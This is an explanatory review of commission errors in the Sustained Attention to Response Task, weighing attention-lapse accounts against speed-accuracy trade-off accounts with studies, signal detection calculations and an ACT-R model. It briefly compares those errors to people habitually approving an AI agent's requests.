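# Commission errors in the Sustained Attention to Response Task, and how far they model a habitual approval click

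## The task, its errors and how they are scored

The Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART) is a short computer test in which people press a key for every digit except one. Psychologists have used it since 1997 to study inattention in patients with brain injuries and in healthy volunteers. They are most interested in commission errors, in which people press the key for the digit they were told to skip. People make these errors often, even though the rule is simple, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame lapses of attention. Others think people choose to go fast and accept more errors, or have already prepared the movement and fail to stop it in time. The cause may also matter outside the laboratory. A person working with an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps, may approve a long run of harmless requests and then approve a dangerous one, which at first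 glance appears similar to a commission error.

### What a participant sees and does

Robertson, Manly and colleagues introduced the task in *Oops!* (1997). A digit from 1 to 9 appears in the middle of the screen for 250 milliseconds, then a mask, a ring with a cross through it, covers the spot for 900 milliseconds. The participant presses a key for every digit except 3. Trials that call for a press are go trials, and those with a 3 are no-go trials. Each digit appears 25 times, which makes 200 go trials and 25 no-go trials. At 1,150 milliseconds each, the 225 trials take 4.3 minutes. The pace is fixed, so pressing faster does not shorten the task.

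Robertson and colleagues told people to give speed and accuracy equal weight, and let them practise on 18 digits first. They switched at random between five font sizes, with digits from 12 to 29 millimetres high, so that people would have to read the digit rather than watch for one familiar shape. The format was still in use in 2026, when *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation on vigilance* described the same digit and mask timing and the same 200 go and 25 no-go trials, presented on a tablet computer.

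Pressing on a no-go trial is a commission error, and failing to press on a go trial is an omission error. Researchers disagree about what a commission error indicates, even when they are only using the test and have no stake in the theory. In the vagus nerve experiment, the researchers counted commission errors as failures of response inhibition because they were interested in the soldier's decision whether to shoot. *Longitudinal Study on Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART)* (Rizzo, Knight and colleagues, 2022) treats the same error as a lapse of sustained attention.

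Rizzo and colleagues also used the fixed version of the task rather than the random one, and error rates from one version do not carry over to the other. In the random version, the no-go digit, 3, may follow any digit. The fixed version repeats the digits 1 to 9 in order, so the 3 appears on every ninth trial, always after a 1 and a 2. Their data came from 3,468 people aged 50 and over in a long-running Irish study of ageing. Each person went through the cycle 23 times, for a total of 207 trials, with each digit on screen for 300 milliseconds and 800 milliseconds between digits. The 1 therefore appeared more than two seconds before the 3, which makes a commission error more surprising than in the random version, because the person could tell that the 3 was coming. *Post-encoding task engagement not attentional load is detrimental to awake consolidation*, which uses both orders, describes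 the random one as typically more demanding of attention.

Other variants change when participants press. In *Dissociation in performance of children with ADHD and high-functioning autism*, the children had to wait for a bold cross that appeared 125 milliseconds after the digit disappeared, a delay the researchers added to curb impulsive pressing. The athletes in *Sport-specific demands on sustained attention in elite athletes* waited for an asterisk to turn bold before pressing. *Stable cognitive performance while adapting to intermittent fasting* instead used instructions that stressed speed in order to provoke errors, and the computer picked a new no-go digit for each session. All of these versions are called SART, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows which version produced it.

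### How often people err, and why so easy a task produces errors

Commission error rates are usually 30 to 50%, and omission error rates 5 to 10% (Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2016, *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*). In a standard run, that is about 8 to 12 wrong presses out of 25 chances and 10 to 20 missed presses out of 200. The raw counts are similar, and commission errors stand out because there are so few chances to make them.

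Single experiments can fall well outside the range. The 17 healthy controls whom Robertson and colleagues matched to their patients averaged 4.0 wrong presses, or 16%. In *The absent mind* (Manly, Robertson and colleagues, 1999), 15 volunteers pressed on about a third of no-go trials under the same timing. Both groups averaged about 40 years of age and had much the same instructions. The gap probably arises because the samples were small and people differ widely. Among the 17 controls, the standard deviation was 3.2 errors. A given person's count is steadier than that might suggest. When 25 volunteers took the test twice within a week, Robertson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the two scores.

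The task is difficult because eight of the nine digits require the same press at the same regular pace, even though almost everyone can easily tell the digits apart. A person who pressed at every digit without reading it would be right 89% of the time. Under these conditions the press becomes a prepotent response, one so well prepared that it occurs unless the person actively stops it. Robertson and colleagues intended the response to the frequent digits to be automatic, so that the rare digit would require deliberate effort.

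Two experiments found more commission errors when go trials made up a larger share of the task. Manly and colleagues gave the same 15 people blocks in which the no-go digit made up 11%, 22% or 50% of trials. As that share rose, commission errors fell from 33% to 26% to 13%, and go responses slowed. Wilson and colleagues tested students on a version with pictures of two military robots in place of digits, and set the share of go trials at 50, 65, 80 and 95%. As the go share rose, commission errors increased, more steeply at the higher shares, and responses became faster, while omission errors showed no reliable trend. Both experiments changed how often people had to press without making the stimuli harder to tell apart.

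This identifies the feature of the design that produces the pattern, but not the psychological cause. Wilson and colleagues point out that two rival accounts both predict the pattern. A long run of go trials might make people inattentive, or it might make fast pressing a worthwhile strategy.

### Vigilance tasks and the reversed format

The SART is a go/no-go task, in which people respond to one class of stimulus and withhold the response to another. Its name suggests a classic vigilance task, in which a person watches for a rare signal and presses only when it comes. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the laboratory study of vigilance tasks to a 1948 publication by Mackworth. His observers detected fewer signals over time, with a robust decline after the first half hour.

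The same lapse of attention produces opposite errors in the two arrangements. In a vigilance task, a person whose mind strays does nothing, which is correct almost all the time, so the lapse shows up only as an omission error if a signal arrives. In the SART, a person whose mind strays may well keep pressing, and pressing at the next digit 3 is a commission error. Robertson and colleagues also reversed the arrangement because, they argued, spotting a simple rare signal can itself become automatic, in which case people score well without attending much. For comparison, they built a rare-press test with the same pace and length as the SART, in which people pressed only when three digits in a row ran upwards or downwards, such as 5, 6, 7 or 4, 3, 2.

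Time on task, which is central to vigilance research, seems to matter little here. Manly and colleagues compared unbroken runs of 225 trials with blocks of 45 trials, each followed by a rest. People made 19.0 commission errors out of 50 in the long runs and 16.7 in the short blocks, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 15 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but that effect would have to be much smaller than the effect of how rare the no-go digit is.

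The two families overlap, however. Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *Continuous performance tests in the assessment of children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, review the clinical tests that grew out of vigilance research. They note that rare events also occur in go/no-go tasks, so rarity alone cannot distinguish the two, and they regard the clinical tests' longer duration as the more specific difference. *Manipulating perceptual parameters in a continuous performance task* offers a more useful distinction here. Turning a rare-press task into a go/no-go task mainly changed the direction of people's bias, from a tendency to miss the signal to a tendency to press when they should not.

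The reversed format of the SART allows the same comparison with the same digits. People press only for the 3 and withhold the press for the other eight digits. In *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) randomly assigned 78 people to the standard or the reversed rule, with or without an enforced delay before the press. They showed each digit for only 50 milliseconds, a fifth of the usual time, then immediately covered it with a mask made of digit-like line segments. Without the delay, people pressed on 38% of no-go trials under the standard rule and on less than 1% under the reversed rule.

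A commission error means something different under each rule. In the standard format it is a press for a 3, while in the reversed format it is a press for any other digit, and someone who failed to notice a 3 would commit an omission. The near absence of commission errors under the reversed rule therefore does not alone prove that people noticed the 3s. Showing that requires a score that takes both kinds of error into account.

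### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions on uncertain evidence, provides such a score. It separates how well a person's presses distinguish go from no-go digits from how ready the person is to press at all. Let H be the share of go trials on which the person presses and F the share of no-go trials on which the person presses. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that one half becomes 0, larger shares become positive numbers and smaller shares negative ones. Then

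$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Sensitivity, d′, is zero when a person presses at the same rate for both kinds of digit, and increases as the difference between the rates grows. The criterion, c, is zero when omission and commission errors are equally likely. A negative c means a bias towards pressing.

Bedi and colleagues observed presses on 38% of no-go trials. If a person with that rate also pressed on 98% of go trials, a figure assumed here for illustration, z(0.98) would be about 2.05 and z(0.38) about −0.31. Subtracting the second value from the first gives a d′ of about 2.36, and averaging the two and changing the sign gives a c of about −0.87. This person tells the digits apart rather well and has a strong bias towards pressing.

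The table shows the errors expected in a standard run at three criteria, with d′ held at 2.36 so that only the leaning changes.

| Criterion c | Go trials pressed | No-go trials pressed | Omissions in 200 | Commissions in 25 | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.87 | 98% | 38% | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| +0.87 | 62% | 2% | 76 | 0.5 | 76.5 |

A person with the same d′ but no bias would make a third as many commission errors but twice as many errors overall. With eight go trials to every no-go trial, a bias towards pressing is an advantage if every error counts the same. The criterion that minimises total errors is −ln(8)/d′, which for this d′ is −0.88, almost exactly the imagined person's criterion. The match is this close partly because of the invented 98%. With 95%, the low end of the omission range that Wilson and colleagues give, d′ would be 1.95 and c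 −0.67, while the error-minimising criterion would be −1.07. So even a person who presses for four 3s in ten may be pressing less readily than someone who only wanted to make as few mistakes as possible.

For the standard format, Bedi and colleagues report an average d′ of 2.70, compared with an average of 2.43 for vigilance tasks in a 1995 meta-analysis. They suggest that clearly presented digits may be too easy to discriminate for the SART to count as a vigilance task. In the reversed format, d′ averaged more than 4. To score that high, people must press for most of the 3s as well as leave the other digits alone, which addresses the worry about omissions. Because the z-score for a rate of 0 or 1 is infinite, researchers adjust these rates slightly before calculating d′. Bedi and colleagues used the log-linear correction, which adds half a press to each count and one trial to each total.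 With 200 trials of one kind and 25 of the other, this caps d′ at about 4.9. Scores in the reversed format are close to that ceiling, so a difference between 4.2 and 4.6 would mean very little.

There are so few no-go trials that one extra wrong press changes F by four percentage points. An individual's d′ and c are therefore rough estimates, and group averages are more reliable.

Conventions also differ between papers. The definitions above treat the go digit as the signal. In *Social Robots for Evaluating Attention State in Older Adults*, a hit is a correct withholding on a no-go trial and a false alarm is a missing press on a go trial. Swapping the labels leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a reader who compares two papers without checking their definitions could mistake a bias towards pressing for caution. Instead of using signal detection theory, some researchers combine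 accuracy and speed in one score. *Effects of A Brief Resonance Frequency Breathing Exercise on Heart Rate Variability* uses a "skill index", the percentage of no-go trials on which a person correctly withholds divided by the mean response time on go trials. Someone who withholds on 80% of no-go trials and responds in 400 milliseconds gets the same score as someone who manages 60% in 300 milliseconds. That is fair if the second person simply traded accuracy for speed, but some researchers believe faster pressing is itself a sign of inattention, in which case it should not raise the score.

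These scores don't show what happened on a single trial. One person might read every digit correctly whenever they look, but press without looking on 38% of trials. Another might look every time but press too readily. Both could have an F of 0.38, and if both press on 98% of go trials, they have the same d′ and the same c. Klein and Feltmate describe a similar problem in vigilance research, where a period of inattention to the display is hard to distinguish from a more cautious criterion combined with lower sensitivity. A strongly negative c in the SART could come from a person who has settled on fast pressing or from one who keeps pressing while their attention comes and goes.

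### Approval prompts

In an approval prompt, an AI agent asks a person to allow or refuse its next action. For example, an agent working on a piece of software might show the person a command it wants to run on their computer, then wait for them to click to approve or refuse. Suppose forty requests in a row are harmless, to read a file or run a test, and the forty-first would delete a folder the person needs. Someone who has clicked "approve" forty times may click it again. In a comparison with the SART, approving corresponds to the go response, the dangerous request to the 3, and an unsafe approval, meaning approval of an action the person should have refused, to the commission error. The scoring also carries over in principle, with H as the share of safe requests that the person approves and F as the share of dangerous requests that they approve. But the errors in the two tasks may have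 different causes, and how far the likeness goes depends in part on what makes people press for the 3.

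## The view that errors are lapses of attention

Robertson and colleagues begin with everyday slips, such as pouring cream into a coffee that a guest wanted black, or throwing away the vegetables and keeping the peelings. They built the SART to produce the same kind of mistake in a laboratory. They think people make such slips when attention drifts away from a familiar action and the action continues automatically. They define sustained attention as the ability to keep consciously processing something that is too repetitive and dull to hold attention on its own. Pressing in the SART soon takes very little attention, so a person can drift off for several seconds and still respond correctly until a 3 appears and they have to withhold the press.

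On this view, errors come from brief lapses of attention. Robertson and colleagues found no reliable change in errors or response times over the four-minute task, and took this as a sign that attention fluctuates from moment to moment instead of steadily declining. They acknowledge that 25 no-go trials are too few to trace a decline in errors properly.

### Evidence from patients with brain injuries

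A blow to the head often damages the frontal lobes and the white matter, the fibres that connect different parts of the brain. Earlier research had linked both to sustained attention, and most people with severe injuries have trouble concentrating. Robertson and colleagues therefore tested 34 patients, 9 to 18 months after injuries that had put them in hospital for at least two days. They compared 22 of them with 17 healthy controls who were similar in age, sex and estimated IQ before the injury. On the SART, the patients averaged 7.6 wrong presses out of 25, against 4.0 for the controls. The patients did no worse than the controls on the more conventional rare-press test with runs of three digits. They missed an average of 3.9 runs and the controls 5.0, a difference that was not statistically significant.

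Patients with worse injuries also made more errors. Hospital records for 30 patients included a score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which a lower number means a deeper coma. These scores correlated at −0.58 with SART errors made about a year later, a strong relationship for a four-minute test.

But frontal damage can also make it harder to hold back a response, and a patient with that problem would press for the 3 even while paying full attention. To try to separate the two explanations, Robertson and colleagues gave the patients three tests that they thought would be sensitive to poor inhibition. These included the Stroop test, in which people have to ignore a misleading word, and a card-sorting test in which they have to abandon a rule that has stopped working. None of the three accounted for more than about 2% of the variation in SART errors. When the researchers added two tests of sustained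 attention from a clinical battery, the figure rose to between 27 and 32%.

This is decent evidence for the lapse view, but it depends on how well the Stroop and card-sorting tests measure the relevant kind of inhibition. Ignoring a word or dropping an old rule is different from stopping a finger that is about to move, and a person could be good at one and bad at the other. Robertson and colleagues recognized this problem but could not think of a test of response inhibition that did not also require sustained attention. They concluded that they could not fully rule out the alternatives.

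Healthy controls averaged 328 milliseconds per press over the four presses before an error, and 377 over the four before a correct withholding. Robertson and colleagues interpreted the faster presses as a sign that people had begun to anticipate the digits instead of reading them, but someone who had decided to hurry would show the same pattern.

### Mindlessness, mind-wandering and a neglected goal

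*Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks* points out that researchers often call any poor stretch of performance "mind-wandering" or a "lapse". These words cover at least three different ideas about what goes wrong before someone presses for the 3, and those ideas lead to different expectations about what the person was thinking.

In the mindlessness version of this view, which is closest to that of Robertson and colleagues, awareness of the task fades while the hand keeps responding. Manly and colleagues give an example from the 1983 FA Cup Final. A Brighton defender failed to stop a Manchester United player from scoring, raised his arms in celebration along with the scorer, and noticed only when his arms were fully up. He need not have been thinking about anything else. If SART errors are like this, people should make them when their thoughts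 have left the task, and it should matter little whether they were daydreaming or their mind was blank. Errors should be rare when people are thinking about the digits.

The mind-wandering version, associated with the psychologists Smallwood and Schooler, gives thoughts about other things a larger role. Attention has a limited capacity, so a person who starts planning dinner or going over an argument has less of it left for the digits. Errors should then follow such thoughts, and people who have more of them should make more errors. Going blank would not explain much on its own. *Modulating mind-wandering in dysphoria* (Murphy, Macpherson and colleagues, 2013) cites an older study of depressed people, whose lapses in everyday life and while reading came mostly from mind-wandering rather than from going blank. That result gives this version some support, but it may not carry over to the task,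 because reading gives the mind far more to follow than a stream of digits does.

In the executive-control version, associated with McVay and Kane, errors occur when the person fails to keep the goal of withholding active. Manly and colleagues had already described how this could happen, using a theory in which actions compete for control of behaviour. Each action has a level of activation, which rises when something in the surroundings triggers it. A supervisory system can also boost an action that the surroundings do not support. In the SART, every go digit boosts the press, but nothing outside the person boosts withholding until a 3 appears, and by then the press is already much more active. The person therefore has to keep withholding nearly ready throughout the run of go trials. If its activation falls too low, they press when the 3 appears. On this account, more frequent no-go digits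 make the task easier because every 3 also serves as a reminder to withhold.

If that is right, people can make errors while thinking about the task. Someone annoyed about their last mistake, or wondering how many trials are left, is in a sense thinking about the task but may still have lost track of the goal. Errors should also be more common during off-task thought, because weak control lets in stray thoughts as well as letting the goal fade. Murphy and colleagues report that McVay and Kane found more mind-wandering among people with lower working memory capacity, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. That fits, but it would also fit the mind-wandering version if low capacity leads to more daydreaming.

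Murphy and colleagues gave 43 adults the standard SART and a version in which half the trials were no-go trials. People made more commission errors on the SART and reported more mind-wandering after it, as all three versions of the view predict. Errors increased especially sharply among people with symptoms of depression, but their reported mind-wandering increased about as much as everyone else's. If stray thoughts were the only cause of the errors, their mind-wandering should also have increased more. This is a weak test, though, because only ten of the participants had even mild depression, and participants described their thoughts on a questionnaire after finishing each task, when they may have forgotten a good deal. Interrupting people during the task to ask what they are thinking gives a closer record.

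### Three depths of disengagement

The three versions treat attention as either on the task or off it, or nearly so. *Anatomy of an error* (Cheyne et al., 2009) instead describes three states of increasing disengagement and matches each to a measurable feature of the presses.

In the shallowest state, which they call occurrent task inattention, attention to the current digit comes and goes. The person still knows what they are doing and mostly does it, but their response times become more variable. Murphy and colleagues explain why variability might be a good sign of this state. A person who reads every digit may press at a steady speed, and so may a person who reads none of them and taps along to the rhythm. Someone who switches between the two will have a mixture of fast and slow presses. Variability could therefore drop again if a person became completely mindless, so low variability does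 not by itself show good attention. Robertson and colleagues' patients had more variable response times than the controls, with average standard deviations of 99 and 68 milliseconds respectively.

The next state is generic task inattention, in which the person has stopped attending to the task as a whole but keeps pressing. It is marked by anticipations, which are presses made too soon after the digit appears for the person to have read it. People can anticipate because the digits appear at a regular pace, so they know when the next one is due.

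In the deepest state, response disengagement, the person also stops pressing and so misses go trials. Seli, Jonker and colleagues (2013), in *Enhancing SART Validity by Statistically Controlling Speed-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, report that Cheyne and colleagues found unusually slow presses before omissions, as one would expect if responding falters before it stops.

The model is meant to explain commission errors. Variable response times, anticipations and omissions each predicted some of the differences in commission errors that the other two did not. This is a little strange for omissions, because a person who has stopped pressing altogether will correctly do nothing the next time the digit 3 appears. This state, response disengagement, looks more like inattention in a vigilance task. Omissions can still predict commission errors if people who sometimes stop responding also spend more time in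 the two shallower states. The link would then reflect which people are prone to inattention, and would not mean that a person passes through all three states before each error.

Cheyne and colleagues also propose that the states and performance affect each other. An error may bring a person's attention back. In Robertson and colleagues' data, the healthy controls slowed from 328 to 363 milliseconds after an error, while the patients hardly changed (345 to 349). Worrying about an error might also make things worse.

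The model's main weakness is that all three of its measures can have causes other than inattention. *A Nomothetic Span Approach to the Construct Validation of Sustained Attention Consistency* treats omissions as possible signs of complete disengagement, and commission errors as signs that people have been captured by monotonous responding. It also warns that long response times can come from people who are generally slow or who have just changed strategy, for example by being more careful after a mistake. Anticipations can occur because a person trying to be as fast as possible will sometimes press too soon. The model plausibly describes how attention might fail, but someone who doubts the lapse view could accept all three correlations and explain them differently.

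### The link with everyday slips

Evidence from outside the task might help here. The best known comes from the Cognitive Failures Questionnaire, whose 25 questions ask how often people make mistakes such as throwing away the matchbox and pocketing the used match, or daydreaming when they ought to be listening. According to Manly and colleagues, earlier attempts to find a laboratory task that tracked the answers had been disappointing, so it was notable that the SART appeared to do so.

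Robertson and colleagues had 60 healthy volunteers fill in questionnaires about how often they made such slips, and a friend or relative also rated 58 of them. SART scores correlated at −0.27 with the volunteers' own answers and −0.29 with the other person's. Robertson and colleagues predicted and reported that people with more slips made more errors, so these correlations should be positive if the scores count errors. The scores most likely count correct withholdings instead, since they correlate positively with the number of correct answers on the rare-press test.

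Either way the correlations are small, accounting for only 7 to 8% of the variation in SART scores. With 60 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.27 runs from about 0.02 to 0.49, so the true correlation could be close to zero or fairly substantial. Robertson and colleagues stress that the rare-press test had no significant correlation with the questionnaire. But in a sample of this size any correlation below about 0.25 would fail to reach significance, and the SART's was only just above that. The difference between the two tests may therefore be much smaller than the significance results suggest.

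Manly and colleagues found a clearer difference by comparing extremes. From 60 new questionnaires, they picked the 15 people who reported the most slips and the 15 who reported the fewest. The absent-minded group averaged 8.27 commission errors out of 25, and the other group averaged 4.60. Leaving out the middle half makes the link look stronger than it is among people in general. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a gap this size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 in an unselected group, which is still within the range the earlier result allows.

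The same 30 people also did a version with short blocks in which half the trials were no-go trials. The absent-minded group made 2.00 errors and the others 1.73, and the difference was no longer significant. Manly and colleagues argue that the original difference must have come from attention, because people still had to withhold presses in this version but no longer had to sustain attention for long. The comparison has two problems. Both groups made so few errors that a difference could hardly have appeared, as Manly and colleagues acknowledge. And the press is less prepotent when only half the trials call for it, so a researcher who blames poor inhibition would also expect the difference to shrink.

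About two years later, Manly and colleagues tested 14 of these people again, seven from each group. With the no-go digit on 11% of trials, the absent-minded group made 9.43 errors out of 30 and the others 3.71. At 25% the figures were 8.43 and 2.14, and at 50% both groups averaged less than one error. It is impressive that questionnaire answers from two years earlier still predicted who would do badly. But since these were the same people, the result shows that the difference was stable and is not an independent replication.

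Seli and colleagues list other studies that found the link. One, led by Smilek, used the same questionnaire, and others, led by Cheyne and by Smilek, used a different one about errors caused by inattention. The link does not depend on one laboratory in Cambridge, so it is reasonably well established, but what it means is much less clear.

Questionnaires record only the slips that people notice and remember, which was a serious problem with the brain-injured patients. Among the 21 for whom Robertson and colleagues had ratings, SART errors correlated at 0.44 with what relatives reported, but none of the 11 measures examined, including SART errors, correlated significantly with the patients' own answers. The relatives may have been better witnesses, but what they noticed was not specific to the SART. Their ratings correlated more strongly with a test of rapid mental addition (−0.73) and with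 how long the patient's memory had been disturbed after the injury (0.58), so they may mostly have been noticing how badly injured the patient was.

Even when the answers are accurate, the questionnaire measures only how often people make slips, and people can make the same slip for different reasons. Someone might put the used match in their pocket because they were thinking about work, because they were in a hurry, or because the movement had started and they could not stop it in time. A person who tends to rush would report more slips at home and make more commission errors in the laboratory without being any less attentive than other people. The correlation shows that SART errors have something in common with everyday mistakes, but not that the common factor is attention. It is even weaker evidence of what happened before any particular press.

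Manly and colleagues thought they could discount rushing because the absent-minded group did not respond significantly faster than the others. The evidence for this is thin. In the first experiment the p-value for the difference in speed was 0.18, and with 30 people the test could easily have missed a real difference. In the follow-up, on the standard mix of digits, the absent-minded group averaged 356 milliseconds and the others 379. That difference was not significant either, but it was in the direction that rushing would produce, and with seven people in each group only a very large effect would have reached significance.

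Seli and colleagues took a more direct approach and compared the SART with a test in which fast responding brings no advantage. Students pressed a key in time with a regular tone 900 times, and the researchers measured how uneven their timing was. Timing tends to become more uneven when people report that their attention has drifted. If both tests measure lapses, people who do badly on one should do badly on the other. Among 108 students, the correlation between uneven timing and SART errors was only 0.13, which was not significant. When the researchers controlled for each student's response speed in the SART, the correlation rose to 0.31 and became significant. This supports the idea that lapses cause some commission errors, since students who made more errors than their speed would predict also kept time less well. The lapses were hard to see in the raw error counts because faster students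 made more errors, with a correlation of 0.77 between speed and errors.

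## The view that errors are the price of choosing speed

Among those 108 students, the faster ones made more errors, and some researchers think this explains most errors in the SART. On their view, people can read the digits perfectly well but press early, because pressing is right on eight trials out of nine and they accept an occasional wrong press in exchange for speed. Experimenters encourage this by asking for speed and accuracy equally, although someone who presses sooner has less time to read the digit. Bedi (2015), in *The Effects of Response Probability on Commission Errors*, calls the instructions impossible to carry out.

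If this view is right, a high error count mostly reflects how a person has balanced speed against accuracy, and says little about whether their mind was on the task. A patient who makes more errors than a healthy volunteer might simply be responding faster.

### How the two-strategy model works

In 2004, Peebles and Bothell turned the idea into a computer model using ACT-R, a system that simulates human thought and movement by selecting each step from competing if–then rules. Their simulated participant sees digits on a screen and responds with a mouse, using one of two strategies on each trial. With "encode and click", it clicks as soon as it detects a digit, without identifying it. With "encode and check", it identifies the digit first and clicks only if the digit calls for a click. Checking prevents the error but takes longer on every trial, including the 200 on which clicking without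 checking would have been correct.

Each strategy has a utility, a running estimate of how well it pays. ACT-R at that time calculated it as

$$U = PG - C$$

where P is the estimated chance that the strategy succeeds, G is what a success is worth, and C is the time the strategy takes. ACT-R measures both G and C in seconds. The two utilities start out equal and then change from trial to trial. A correct click raises the utility of clicking, and a click on a no-go digit lowers it. The model favours the strategy with the higher utility, but it adds some random noise to each comparison, so the weaker strategy still gets a turn, especially when the two are close.

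As an invented example, suppose a success is worth 0.8 seconds, clicking takes 0.35 seconds, and checking takes 0.45 seconds and never fails. If clicking has succeeded on 9 of its last 10 uses, its utility is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.35, or 0.37. Checking has a utility of 0.35, so the model mostly clicks. Then a 3 appears and it clicks again. Clicking has now succeeded on 9 of 11 uses, so its utility drops to about 0.30, and the model mostly checks, which makes it slower. The noise still produces a click now and then, usually on a go digit, and five correct clicks bring the utility back up to 0.35. Fast clicks then become common again until the model clicks on another 3.

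The model therefore slows down after an error and gradually speeds up again, as people do. Someone who fixed the balance between speed and accuracy at the start would not show this pattern, so Bedi prefers this model to simpler versions of the speed account. The model also explains why people make more errors when no-go digits are rare. If half the trials were no-go trials, clicking would succeed only half the time, its utility in the example would fall to 0.05, and the model would nearly always check.

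People can learn from their errors in this way only if they notice them, and they nearly always do, at least afterwards. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants were aware of 99.1% of their commission errors.

Wilson and colleagues report that the model predicts the relationship between people's go response times and how often they make commission errors. This supports the model, but only modestly, because any mixture of a fast, careless strategy and a slow, careful one will produce more errors when responses are faster. Changes from one trial to the next are a harder test, because they depend on the rule for updating the utilities. Other researchers can examine these changes with the public code, *act r sart model*, which simulates 100 participants and prints each one's response times and errors.

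A good fit would not settle whether errors come from choosing speed, because a model that includes inattention can also fit the data. In *Modeling distracted performance*, Hawkins, Mittner and colleagues (2023) describe a race between a decision based on the digit and a rhythmic response unrelated to it. The rhythmic response follows the regular pace of the task, and if it wins, the person presses regardless of which digit is on the screen. In this model, a fast error is more like absent-minded tapping than a choice to risk mistakes for speed. The researchers say theirs is the first integrated model to explain quantitatively all the features of SART performance that stay stable over time.

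The two-strategy model is also closer to the lapse view than the phrase "they can read the digits" suggests. On an "encode and click" trial, the simulated participant clicks before identifying the 3, as a person whose mind had wandered might. The two views differ on why people press without reading. In the model, they do it because it has worked so far, so they should do it less when it stops working.

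Bedi tested this by giving students two buttons. They pressed the left one for the digits 1 to 4, the right one for 6 to 9, and neither for 5. When both buttons are needed equally often, a person who keeps clicking one without reading the digits will be wrong on 125 of 225 trials, or 56%, compared with 11% in the standard task. Bedi also made one button correct for 70% or 90% of go trials, which lowers the error rate from always clicking that button to 38% or 20%. In three experiments with 80 students, commission errors fell sharply when the two buttons were equally likely and increased with how often people used a button, as Bedi had predicted from the model.

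Bedi argues that these results challenge the lapse view because the model explains them without any attention process. But he accepts that the lapse view can explain the second result too, since a more frequent press becomes more automatic. Two equally likely buttons also stop people from preparing a single movement, so the drop in errors is what we would expect if prepared movements cause the errors.

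### What speed is worth

A rough calculation shows how fast pressing could be sensible. A careful person might press after 450 milliseconds and make commission errors on 10% of no-go trials, while a quick person might press after 350 milliseconds and make them on 50%. Over 200 go trials the quick person saves 20 seconds, and over 25 no-go trials they make 12.5 errors instead of 2.5. With ten more errors for 20 seconds saved, pressing fast is sensible if they mind an extra error less than spending two more seconds on the task.

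The same trade looks worse when no-go trials are more common. Suppose speeding up always saves 0.1 seconds per go trial and always raises the commission error rate by 40 percentage points. If g is the share of go trials, speed pays as long as an error costs less than

$$\frac{0.1\,g}{0.4\,(1-g)} \text{ seconds.}$$

| Share of go trials | Speed pays if an error costs less than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 seconds |
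| 65% | 0.46 seconds |
| 80% | 1.0 second |
| 89% (standard SART) | 2.0 seconds |
| 95% | 4.75 seconds |

Someone who minds an error about as much as losing a second and a half should therefore be careful when 80% of trials are go trials and quick when 89% are. The limit also rises much faster towards the bottom of the table. The exact figures mean little, because real people don't switch between two fixed speeds, and the time they save and the errors they add will change with the go share. But the calculation shows that a small change in the task could make a sensible person behave quite differently.

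Mozer, Colagrosso and Huber (2001), in *A Rational Analysis of Cognitive Control in a Speeded Discrimination Task*, used similar reasoning for a task in which people sorted stimuli into two classes, one of them rare. People made more errors on the rare class and responded to it more slowly. Mozer and colleagues explained this by assuming that people try to minimise an overall cost. On that account, someone handling the task sensibly can still make more errors on one class than on the other.

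An obvious objection is that the SART runs at a fixed pace, so a quick person gains nothing from the 20 seconds. Speed must therefore be worth something for another reason. Perhaps the experimenter asked for it, or being quick feels like doing well, or people carry the habit over from ordinary work, where finishing each step sooner usually means finishing the whole job sooner. None of these reasons gives a definite number of seconds to weigh against an error. If researchers can pick whatever number makes people's behaviour look sensible, the calculation can explain almost any result.

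### Changing the share of go trials

In their robot experiment, Wilson and colleagues tried to separate the speed account from the lapse view by asking people about their thoughts as well as counting errors. Thirty undergraduates, aged 20 to 54, did the four tasks in random order. Go stimuli made up 50 to 95% of the pictures, depending on the task, and the experimenters told the students the share before each task. Each task had 208 trials and the usual SART timing. Before the first task and after every task, the students filled in a questionnaire, rating from 1 to 5 how often they had had each of 16 kinds of thought about the task and 16 kinds of unrelated thought. The researchers left out two students who made so many errors of both kinds that they did not seem to be following the instructions, so the analysis covers 28.

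Each account predicts different ratings. If a high go share makes people mindless, they should report less thought, both about the task and unrelated to it. If it makes their minds wander, they should report more unrelated thoughts and fewer about the task. If people are trading accuracy for speed while monitoring their performance, they should think more about the task as they make more errors.

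Commission errors rose most steeply at the higher go shares, and at 95% the students withheld the press on only about 30% of no-go trials. Thoughts about the task also increased with the go share (p = 0.033), and they were significantly more frequent after the 80% and 95% tasks than before them. Unrelated thoughts decreased, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.10). These results count against the idea that a high go share causes errors by making people daydream. They also count against plain mindlessness, under which people should have had fewer thoughts about the task.

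Wilson and colleagues suggest that a threshold may lie between 65 and 80% go trials, beyond which the prepared press becomes much harder to hold back. The largest drop in response times seemed to fall in that range. The data support a curve rather than a straight line, but the study tested only four proportions of go trials, too few to distinguish a threshold from a smoothly steepening curve. At 95% go trials, each person also had only about ten no-go trials, so one wrong press changed that person's error rate by about ten percentage points.

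The experiment has another weakness as a test of the speed account. The students were told that 95% of the pictures would require a press, which encourages people to go fast. The standard instructions don't state a percentage, though anyone who has understood the rule can work out that the 3 will be rare. The students may therefore have chosen their speed more deliberately than people usually do.

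The thought ratings also can't show what a student was thinking in the second before a wrong press. Each rating covers more than four minutes, and the students gave it after they had seen how badly the task was going. Someone who had just pressed for most of the no-go pictures would remember worrying about it. Wilson and colleagues recognise that errors may have caused the thoughts, and that worry about one's performance could itself count as mind-wandering. A student could read most of the pictures, drift off for three seconds, press wrongly, and spend the next half minute annoyed about it. They would report plenty of thoughts about the task even though a lapse had caused the error.

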